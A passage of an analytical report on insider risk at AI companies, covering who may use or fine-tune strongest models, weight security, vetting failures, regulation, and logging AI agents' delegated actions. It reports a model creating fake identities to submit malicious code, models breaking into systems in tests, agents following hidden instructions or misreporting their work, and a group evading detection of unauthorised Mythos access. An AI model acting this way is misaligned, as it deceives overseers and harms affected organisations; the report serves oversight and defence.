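A lot depends on how often the detector makes errors. Somebody can investigate 54 alarms a year, but if the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff every day, that person will find about 50 false alarms every morning and will soon stop looking. Something like this happened with outsiders at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new intrusion system there gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards apparently got tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other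 protesters got through four layers of fences and spent some time hammering on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons.

Suppose the institution draws up a list of 50 people who may fine-tune or deploy the model, takes those powers away from everyone else, and runs the detector only on the people on the list. The number of false alarms falls from about 50 to about 0.5, a 99% reduction. How the precision changes depends on how many of the 50 people listed are culprits.

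| Group under watch | Expected culprits | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 50 listed people, as risky as average staff | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 50 listed people, including one culprit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 65% |
| 50 listed people, including all five culprits | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 91% |

A shorter list always reduces the work, but it raises the share of alarms that are right only if culprits are more common on the list than among staff in general. They might be, if spies deliberately seek out jobs with access to the weights, or if people misuse the model mainly because they have the power to alter it. Careful vetting lowers that share. If it halves the rate of misuse among the people on the list, only about 4% of the alarms will be right. The drop in misuse is good, but a reviewer who sees one false alarm after another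 may decide that the detector is broken.

The smaller workload is useful even if the precision stays the same. A reviewer with one alarm every two years can spend a week on it. The institution could also make the detector much more sensitive. If it caught 99% of culprits but wrongly flagged 10% of innocent people, it would produce 500 false alarms across the whole staff but only five among the 50.

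A list also allows a simpler alarm that needs no statistics. If the account of a payroll clerk who isn't on the list starts a fine-tuning run, either the clerk is breaking the rules, someone has stolen the clerk's password, or the list is out of date. An out-of-date list will cause some false alarms, but an administrator can settle each one in a minute. This seems to me the best argument for named authorisation in detecting misuse, because role-based access can't provide this alarm if everyone in a large department has permission to fine-tune.

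The same arithmetic applies to warnings from colleagues. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. But innocent people can also worry their colleagues, because they are going through a divorce or have a bad temper. If 5% of the innocent staff did so in the institution with 5,000 staff, about 250 innocent people would raise concern along with the five culprits, and only 2% of the employees who caused concern would be guilty. A colleague's worry is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone, though it is a good reason to talk to them.

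### Two insiders whom their employers trusted

Vetting is supposed to keep dangerous people off the list. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, infecting at least 22 people and killing five of them. In 2008 investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's infectious disease laboratory, who died before any trial.

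Ivins had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax, having helped develop a vaccine against it. The letters praised Allah and called for death to America, but Ivins had no sympathy for al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence suggests that he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, and so in his own work, and that he may not have meant to kill anyone. Screening for loyalty or terrorist links would not detect someone like that. His employer knew who worked with anthrax, but investigators still took about seven years to settle on him.

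The FBI began checking individual laboratory staff soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, though a records check can easily miss warped judgement. Laboratories' own suitability assessments are better suited to detecting it, but they depend on people reporting what they see. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Some officers knew that he would soon transfer to another base and no longer be their responsibility.

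Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. In 2013 he used that access to leak an estimated 1.7 million classified documents, according to Vance and colleagues. The case is a discouraging test of naming, because a log can't deter someone who intends to take public responsibility for the act, and Snowden identified himself publicly within days of the first news stories.

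The NSA responded by introducing a two-person rule for sensitive information and trying to cut the number of administrators with broad access. Both measures limit what one trusted person can do, so they would still help if the vetting failed again. At the research institute, they would apply first to the four system administrators who can access the weights. Vance and colleagues add that such restrictions greatly hamper people who need the information for their work.

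Two-person approval makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out, because both people can be coerced or can work together. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves had taken the managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. In a database of crimes at guarded sites that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of cases involved several insiders working together.

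Insiders can also use the security system itself to find out whether they are being investigated. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who spied for Moscow, did this by searching the bureau's database for his own name. Few employees have a good reason to look themselves up, so a log of searches would have given a reviewer an easy lead, as long as the reviewer was not Hanssen or one of his friends.

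These cases show that a trusted, individually identifiable person can still do enormous damage, and that an institution shouldn't relax its other controls for people on the list. They don't prove that vetting is useless, because case studies leave out the applicants whom vetting turned away and so make failures look more common than they are.

### Treating employees better

Some of CERT's own researchers think organisations rely too much on watching and punishing people. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, argue that employees are less likely to turn against an employer they believe values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. Psychologists call this belief perceived organisational support. A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, lists flexible working, fair pay,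 help for employees in difficulty and constructive supervision as ways to build this belief.

A badly run system of names and logs could create some of the insider threats it is meant to catch, because heavy monitoring may add to staff grievances, and many saboteurs have a grievance. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

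The direct evidence is weak. Moore and colleagues first examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. All three insiders felt unsupported by their employers, and two were disengaged from their jobs. One got on badly with colleagues, but the other two stayed on fairly good terms with theirs while betraying their employer and their country. This suggests that good relations with colleagues don't rule out insider harm, but three cases can't establish much about causes, and the researchers had selected only disgruntled insiders.

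Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports a survey of people who ran insider-threat programmes, to which 23 of about 90 organisations responded. One person from each organisation estimated how supported its employees felt and how often they stole data or sabotaged systems. An extra point of support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). Fairness had a weaker association, of about a third of a point.

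A respondent who disliked their employer might have given it bad marks for both support and misbehaviour, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated. High levels of theft could also make employers harsher, rather than the reverse. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers. Moore and colleagues accept that the result may not generalise and doesn't show causation.

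Their computer simulation doesn't settle the matter either. It models an organisation of about 1,000 people that has around six insider incidents in 20 years. When employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover 50% faster, the number of incidents falls by half. But the model is built on the assumptions that dissatisfied employees become disgruntled and that a fixed share of the disgruntled attack, so reducing dissatisfaction was almost bound to reduce incidents.

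The university study also measured how much staff trusted their employer, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Trust had a correlation of only −0.07 with willingness to break the access rules, and feeling accountable had one of only −0.11. The belief that the violation would do no harm had a correlation of 0.44. Some employees may have convinced themselves that a favour was harmless because they wanted to do it. Even so, the figures suggest that the institute should tell its engineers exactly why a helpful-only model is dangerous, and not just that their names are in the log.

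Supportive management would probably do little to stop a spy, or someone like Snowden who objects to what the organisation does. It is more likely to help prevent sabotage by people who feel wronged, and Moore and colleagues recommend it as an addition to ordinary security. A list of names also helps. Before a manager demotes or dismisses an engineer, the institute can check whether that person can alter or delete the model, and remove the access before the meeting.

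## How do AI companies decide which staff can use their strongest models?

AI companies publish little about how they choose who may use their strongest models, though they publish a good deal about how they guard model weights. Their publications suggest that most staff get access through their jobs, and that anyone who wants access to the weights also needs a colleague's approval. Companies mostly keep secret how many people have each kind of access and why they might turn someone down.

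### The weeks before release

Companies use a new model themselves before they sell it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. The wait has probably shortened since GPT-4, though companies often don't disclose its length.

During those weeks, employees can do things that nobody outside the company can. Few outsiders have tested the models they use, which often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Some employees work with helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

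Employees with access to unreleased models can have a very large advantage over outsiders. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. This was an admirable use of internal access, but an employee with a similar lead in hacking could do a lot of damage before outsiders had anything comparable to defend themselves with.

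In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Should some models stay inside for good?

By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to make this the norm. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. A possible compromise is to keep the model inside the company and sell products built on it, for instance to scientists.

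The case for limiting a model to employees is that a company can watch a few thousand of them more closely than millions of customers, and can cut off any employee's access in a minute.

But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and there are several reasons to agree. Many of the employees' fears are about models that deceive their overseers, and a list of operators doesn't restrain a model that misbehaves while an authorised engineer is using it. A model that nobody can buy is also more tempting to steal. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities. Finally, keeping models internal would give a few companies exclusive use of the most dangerous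 capabilities, the arrangement Forethought considers worst for the risk of a coup.

Keeping models internal would make the choice of operators matter more. A badly chosen employee has a six-week head start if the company releases the model after six weeks, but if the company never releases it, the head start lasts until a competitor catches up. Companies might also end up keeping models internal for commercial reasons, since, as Delaney and colleagues point out, releasing a model that speeds up AI research would help rivals too.

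### RAND's five levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
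| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Level 3 is the lowest level that should protect against a company's own staff. Higher levels are harder to achieve, partly because a state can recruit or blackmail an insider and then give that person expert help.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed for about RAND's security level 2 for models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also described possible safeguards for internal use of models that might undermine human control, though these address the model's behaviour more than the staff's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal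 or external". These are sensible goals, but an employee couldn't learn from them whether she may use the next model or whom to ask.

### How Anthropic guards its weights

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels and a separate set of permissions for each role. Model weights would have stricter rules. Nobody would have permanent high-level access, and an employee who needed it would have to use a hardware key, give a justification and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Researchers would also get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, which is a good way to shorten an access list because the people removed from it can still do their work.

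Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed ten controls, including a requirement that a second employee approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. Staff can reach the weights only from company-managed devices, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company also collects its logs in one place and uses software to check them for unusual activity.

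Another of the ten restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but would need about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limits. The slower speed would give somebody time to stop the theft before it finished.

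In August 2026, Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It gave no figures.

Anthropic's control on access to its model weights is close to named authorisation, because one person considers each request from another. Anthropic does not say publicly who can approve these requests. If any colleague can, an engineer could ask a friend, and an executive could ask a subordinate. Anthropic withheld some details of this control, citing public safety, so its actual rule may well be stricter than the one it describes.

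### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

These controls belong to ASL-3, the stronger of the two protection tiers Anthropic used for its models in February. In the same report, Anthropic said ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders" because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's standard makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, which it defines broadly as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An engineer with no special skill at espionage meets this definition if her job allows her to request access. The standard therefore promises protection mainly from employees who neither have this access nor can request it.

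According to Anthropic's policy change log, ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. The company widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. It called this a minor revision. The change doesn't seem minor for insider risk, though it was more honest than claiming to meet a standard the company couldn't meet.

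The similar names can also mislead. RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 both cover cybercrime groups, but RAND's level also covers insiders, while ASL-3 covers only the insiders who pose the least danger to the weights.

The second approver, the speed limit and the logs still apply to Anthropic's engineers, but the company doesn't claim that these would be enough to stop them from stealing a model. Other companies may be no better protected and less frank about it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps the exclusion and states that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

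Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes recommendations for the whole industry once AI can automate research on a large scale. It says that even malicious employees with the most access should not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Preventing this, it says, would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. Forethought asked for something very similar.

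However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, because if careful companies slow down by themselves, careless ones will set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing a training run alone, or against building defences alone against the world's best-funded spies. It is a much weaker reason to delay monitoring the chief executive's use of a helpful-only model, since that monitoring would cost very little and wouldn't slow anyone's research.

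Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees. It describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

### Gaps in who is watched and counted

In February, Anthropic was already running automated checks on how its staff used Claude Code, its programming tool. But it noted that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they worked with users' data and the monitor couldn't yet protect that data's privacy well enough. The reason is understandable, but people who handle users' private data are among those whose work a reviewer would most want to see. By the end of August, according to Anthropic, monitoring also covered most other internal use of its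 frontier models as agents.

Users of Anthropic's models for American national security work have passed a much stricter check than most AI company staff. Each must hold at least a Secret clearance, which means the government has vetted them individually, and must work on an approved network. As of February, however, Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the models. The agencies may keep their own logs. If they don't, nobody could tell afterwards which users had misused the model.

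Contractors are easy to overlook. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with this access at roughly 50,000. Only the outside firms that supplied them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, although the company kept transcripts and later found no worrying misuse in those that a new check flagged. (In a separate incident, contractors got hold of a key to Mythos Preview itself.)

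These models still had their training to refuse, so they were not helpful-only. But in March 2026, an executive would presumably have underestimated by tens of thousands how many people could use Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic seems to choose outside users more carefully. It offers Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, only to what it calls "a small number of trusted partners".

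### A promise to the White House

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. One commitment was to protect the weights of unreleased models, including by guarding against insider threats and giving access only to staff who need it for their work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitment on weights into three yes-or-no questions: whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits restricting access to relevant personnel.

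The companies averaged 17% on these questions, compared with 53% across all eight commitments. No company got full marks, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, so at most five can have shown that they limited access to weights. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft each got credit for describing a secure research environment and a system of access control.

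A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that published little about it would score the same as one with no security. The companies had never promised to publish these details, and some of the 16 barely develop models of their own. The two scorers also disagreed on about a quarter of all scores before discussing them with their colleagues, largely because the promises were vague. The study is now nearly two years out of date.

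The study does have a good answer to the argument for secrecy. Each of the three tests had been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could presumably disclose as much without helping a thief. Knowing that an insider programme exists is almost useless to a spy, but it's also of little use to the public, because the test doesn't measure whether the programme works. Anthropic earned its point for having one, and less than five months after the study's cut-off date it widened the exclusion for insiders. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence, and that companies report on what they have done, for instance six months after signing.

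### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose a more demanding version of this idea, in which companies would explain to regulators, under the headings of means, motive and opportunity, why their internal use of a model is acceptably safe.

An insider's means of causing harm are their own skills plus any help the internal model gives them beyond what a public model could. If the internal model is only slightly better than a public one, access to it adds little danger. Companies would test this with controlled experiments, for example by comparing how well experts plan a biological attack with each model. They would also check whether the internal model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. The argument that access adds little danger stops working as models improve, and Anthropic could hardly make it about a model stronger than anything on the market.

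Under motive, companies would describe their background checks, list breaches of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm, and report how many people their insider programme had flagged. Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged employees in a company's favour, but it should count for very little on its own, because a company that never looks will flag nobody. This happened at the police departments that had never audited their plate searches. Delaney and colleagues do warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class vetting.

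The access list falls under opportunity. A company would report how many people have each kind of access and its rules for who may query, fine-tune or copy its riskiest internal models. It would also report whether it logs every interaction, which operations need more than one person's approval, and whether employees can get help confidentially if they think someone is trying to coerce them. Offering confidential help costs little and might help someone whose family is under threat.

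An insider needs all three to do harm, so a company that could reliably remove one would be safe. Delaney and colleagues still want evidence on all three, because any single argument may be wrong. They want the company to update its case within 14 days of an important change, and otherwise to report every quarter.

Headcounts can alert a regulator to changes in access without revealing names. If a company reported 40 people with access to weights in January and 400 in July, the regulator would know to ask why. But a headcount doesn't show whether anyone considered those people individually. The proposal calls for a company's "role-based access control criteria", so a company could comply in full while giving a whole department the helpful-only model by default. To check whether the company considered each person individually, a regulator would need to read a sample of the approvals.

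### Telling regulators but not the public

The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose would hold all the material on insiders, including how the company vets people, what its monitors look for and which operations need a second approver. All of this would help an employee planning a theft. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which they pay experts to break in.

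According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, including material the public can't see. METR then published its own assessment. Anthropic shared the report voluntarily, and the review mainly concerned the model, but the same method would work for access lists.

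There is less reason to keep the headcounts secret than the rest. It's hard to see how knowing that about 40 people can access the weights would help a thief, who could probably learn more about whom to approach from LinkedIn.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on this subject. According to Delaney and colleagues, both laws require frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

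Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company has to describe what it does and then do it. A company that let every employee use its helpful-only model could arguably comply if it disclosed this in its framework and explained how it managed the risk. Publicity would probably discourage such a reckless policy, but it wouldn't discourage companies from writing vague policies.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific but binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must protect against insider threats and tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model internally and what security measures they have. The Code's security appendix also calls on them to explicitly authorise the people who need access to unreleased weights, and to audit that access at least every six months. This is the closest AI regulation comes to named authorisation, but it doesn't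 cover the larger number of employees who only query a model. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the Act doesn't specify whether its rules on powerful models extend to internal use.

None of the three specifically asks how many people can use a helpful-only model, or who approved them.

### Who changed Grok's instructions?

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows what can happen when the rules for changing a system are loose. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.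 The company reversed the change.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see changes.

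xAI evidently knew, at least in February, who had made the change. So it had attribution, and what it lacked was a barrier. Its review process in May seems to have been one that an employee could skip, which makes it more like a request than a form of two-person approval. xAI never publicly named the person responsible for the May change or explained how they got round the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it was a junior engineer or somebody whom nobody felt able to refuse.

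Babuschkin's remark about OpenAI also resembles the moral crumple zone. The employee may have deserved criticism, but so too did whoever let a newcomer single-handedly rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users.

Publishing the prompts was probably the best of xAI's remedies, because the public had noticed both changes before the company announced them. But an employee can change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning or other software without touching the prompt. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a faulty software update and did not suggest that anyone had made it without permission.

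The incidents also bear on what companies should report. Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, updating a system prompt doesn't by itself put a model in scope for a new report. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because companies edit prompts constantly and a chatbot behaving strangely does far less harm than a pandemic. But to address everyday harms, a company's own list should include the people who can edit the prompt of a widely used product.

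### Restricting a discovery

Sometimes the danger comes from a model's findings rather than the model itself. In late 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and much else, and the companies told the US government. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. As with the June order about foreign nationals, a government wanted a say in which employees could do certain work.

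The companies responded on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Limits on who can see a model's findings and limits on who can use the model depend on each other. If a company restricts access to the findings but 2,000 employees can still use the model that produced them, any of those employees might get the same result by asking the same question. This was less of a problem with older secrets. A scientist who knew that a rival had found something still needed years of training and some luck to find it again, whereas an employee may need only the model, enough computing power and the knowledge that there is something to find. A company that restricts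 findings should therefore also restrict the relevant queries, or at least set up an alert for when someone makes them.

Limiting access to a short list of people also can't contain a discovery for long if people elsewhere can make it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The restriction is still worthwhile if it gives banks and governments time to replace the weak systems.

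### What remains unpublished

No major AI company appears to publish how many employees and contractors can query its strongest unreleased model, fine-tune it, or use a helpful-only version. Even Anthropic's fairly detailed account of how it protects its model weights doesn't give the number of people who can access them. It is unclear whether these companies' chief executives have such access, or who would have to approve it. It is also unclear whether access to a helpful-only model ends with the project it was granted for, or how often anyone checks.

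Companies also don't publish how many requests for access they refuse. This number would be easy to collect and wouldn't help a thief. If an approver has agreed to the last 500 requests, the requests may have been unusually reasonable, but a reviewer should check whether the approver has been reading them.

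## Can an action be traced to a person when logins are shared or AI agents do the work?

An AI company that counted everyone with access to its strongest model would be counting accounts. A list of names is useful only if the person using each account is the one named. That may not be the case when staff share their accounts or when AI agents act on someone's behalf.

### Two detectives and the DEA

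According to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*, an agent of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used the login of a police officer in Palos Heights, Illinois, to search Flock's plate-reader network in late January 2025 for a person suspected of an "immigration violation". The officer didn't know about the search. Using plate readers for immigration enforcement is illegal in Illinois.

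The officer, a detective, knew that other people used the login and had confirmed that members of a DEA task force commonly ran searches this way. Senator Ron Wyden (2025) and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi described the case in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in Louisville, Kentucky. WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025) describes 150 searches under one detective's login in February and March 2025. The stated reason was "Immigration" for 27 and "ERO", the federal deportation service, for the other 123. The detective had shared the password with a DEA agent for their joint drug cases, and a police investigation found that he hadn't known about the immigration searches.

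Both logs identified the right account but attributed its use to the wrong person. In Louisville, journalists reading the records noticed the searches because the stated reason was "Immigration", and a city ordinance strictly limits police help with immigration enforcement. The DEA said its agent hadn't known that the searches broke city policy, which may be why the agent typed an honest reason. If the agent had typed "narcotics", the searches would probably still be attributed to the detective.

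### What a hardware key can fix

Passwords are easy to lend because the lender keeps a copy and doesn't have to be there when someone else uses it. They are also easy to steal. Wyden's letter reports that congressional staff found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts.

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides the password. Flock offered it but, as of November 2025, did not require it, and Palos Heights turned it on only after a reporter noticed the password sharing. Wyden argues that it would have forced account holders to approve each login from a new computer. Someone who had shared a password would then at least know when another person was using the account.

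A hardware key ties a login to a person more reliably than a code sent by text message, which a thief can intercept or a lender can read out over the phone. The key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against it. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. Anyone who lends out their key can't use it until they get it back. An institution can also refuse logins from computers it doesn't manage, in which case the borrower needs the lender's laptop too.

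None of this stops people from lending their access on purpose. The detective could hand over the key and the laptop, log in and let someone else use the computer, or run the search as a favour, as the deputy in Hall County did for a co-worker. With an AI model, the lender doesn't have to be in the room, because a short program on an approved laptop could pass friends' questions to the model and send back the answers. Every request would come from the right device with the right key. A reviewer might still notice that one chemist seemed to be asking questions day and night.

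Staff mostly share logins to get their work done, so the best remedy is often to give the borrower a separate account. Institutions can also hold people responsible for lending their logins. Louisville disciplined its detective for sharing the password and made clear that the ban on sharing covers every system, not just the internal network. It also began to require two-factor logins and a crime code for each search.

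### A contractor's way into Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the small group of organisations that could use it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access apparently still worked.

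Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how a group gained access. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models for evaluation work. A data breach at the AI training company Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of other models, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was. To avoid detection, they gave the model tasks like building simple websites instead of cybersecurity work.

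Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that vendor. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that the full scope of the access and the vendor's identity remained unclear. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but that claim rests on the source's word.

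If the source is right, the contractor was approved to use some models, and the software did not check whether that approval covered this one. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. An approval should name the model as well as the person, because a hard-to-guess address does not limit access to people with permission. A log would not have helped much either, because it would presumably have shown a contractor with a valid login making websites, which looks like ordinary evaluation work.

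Anthropic had approved about 50 organisations, each with its own staff. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at these firms probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. Lindner was guessing at the number, but his reasoning is sound. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing that access, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them will.

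### From a changed file back to a person

An AI agent is a program, built around a model, that takes a goal and carries out many steps by itself, such as running code and editing files. It can also start other agents, called sub-agents. Someone who uses an agent deliberately lends it their access, and this is usually allowed.

Suppose an authorised engineer at the research institute tells an AI agent to make the model refuse fewer harmless chemistry questions. The agent starts three sub-agents. One collects questions the model has refused, the second edits the training examples, and the third runs tests. The second deletes 40 examples that teach the model not to explain how to make nerve agents. The institute trains the model on the edited file, and the model now explains how to make them when asked.

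If all the institute's agents share one account, the log will show that "research-agent" deleted the examples, and no person will appear in it. If the agents use the engineer's own login, the log will suggest that she deleted the examples by hand. A useful log would look more like this:

| Who acted | Started by | Permission in use | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, using her own hardware key | Nobody | Approval to fine-tune, valid until June | Gives agent A its goal |
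| Agent A | The engineer's session | Read and edit training data until 6 p.m. | Starts sub-agents A1, A2 and A3 |
| Sub-agent A2 | Agent A | Edit one training file until 6 p.m. | Deletes 40 examples |

A reviewer can start from the deletion and follow the "started by" column up to the engineer and her approval. This works only if every running copy of the model has its own identifier, since a thousand copies may share one model name.

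Each entry should also include the time, the model version and the exact instructions the agent received. If the engineer wrote "refuse fewer harmless questions" and agent A told its sub-agent to "refuse fewer questions", anyone reading the log can see that agent A dropped the word "harmless". The log should also record what the agents read, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page or document.

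The system that stores the training file should log the deletion, since an agent's own account of its work may be wrong or dishonest. Agents can also hide who they are from outsiders. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities in a July test to submit malicious code to the software site GitHub.

The longer a chain is, the more likely it is that a link is missing from the log. If each link has a 99% chance of being logged, a chain of five links is complete about 95% of the time. In a run with a million actions, nobody could trace about 49,000 of them. The institute can mostly avoid this by copying the engineer's identifier into every entry. A reviewer who only wants to know whose authority the agent was using can then skip the links in between.

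The right log entry can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including sub-agents' logs, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. No human team could have read that many transcripts, so the institute would also have to rely on AI to search its agents' logs, and should test how much that search misses.

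### Credentials for agents

Several proposals would use an AI agent's credentials to link it to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the action. The user creates a digital authorisation for the agent, and the service checks it. This could work much like the way people already let an app read their online calendar.

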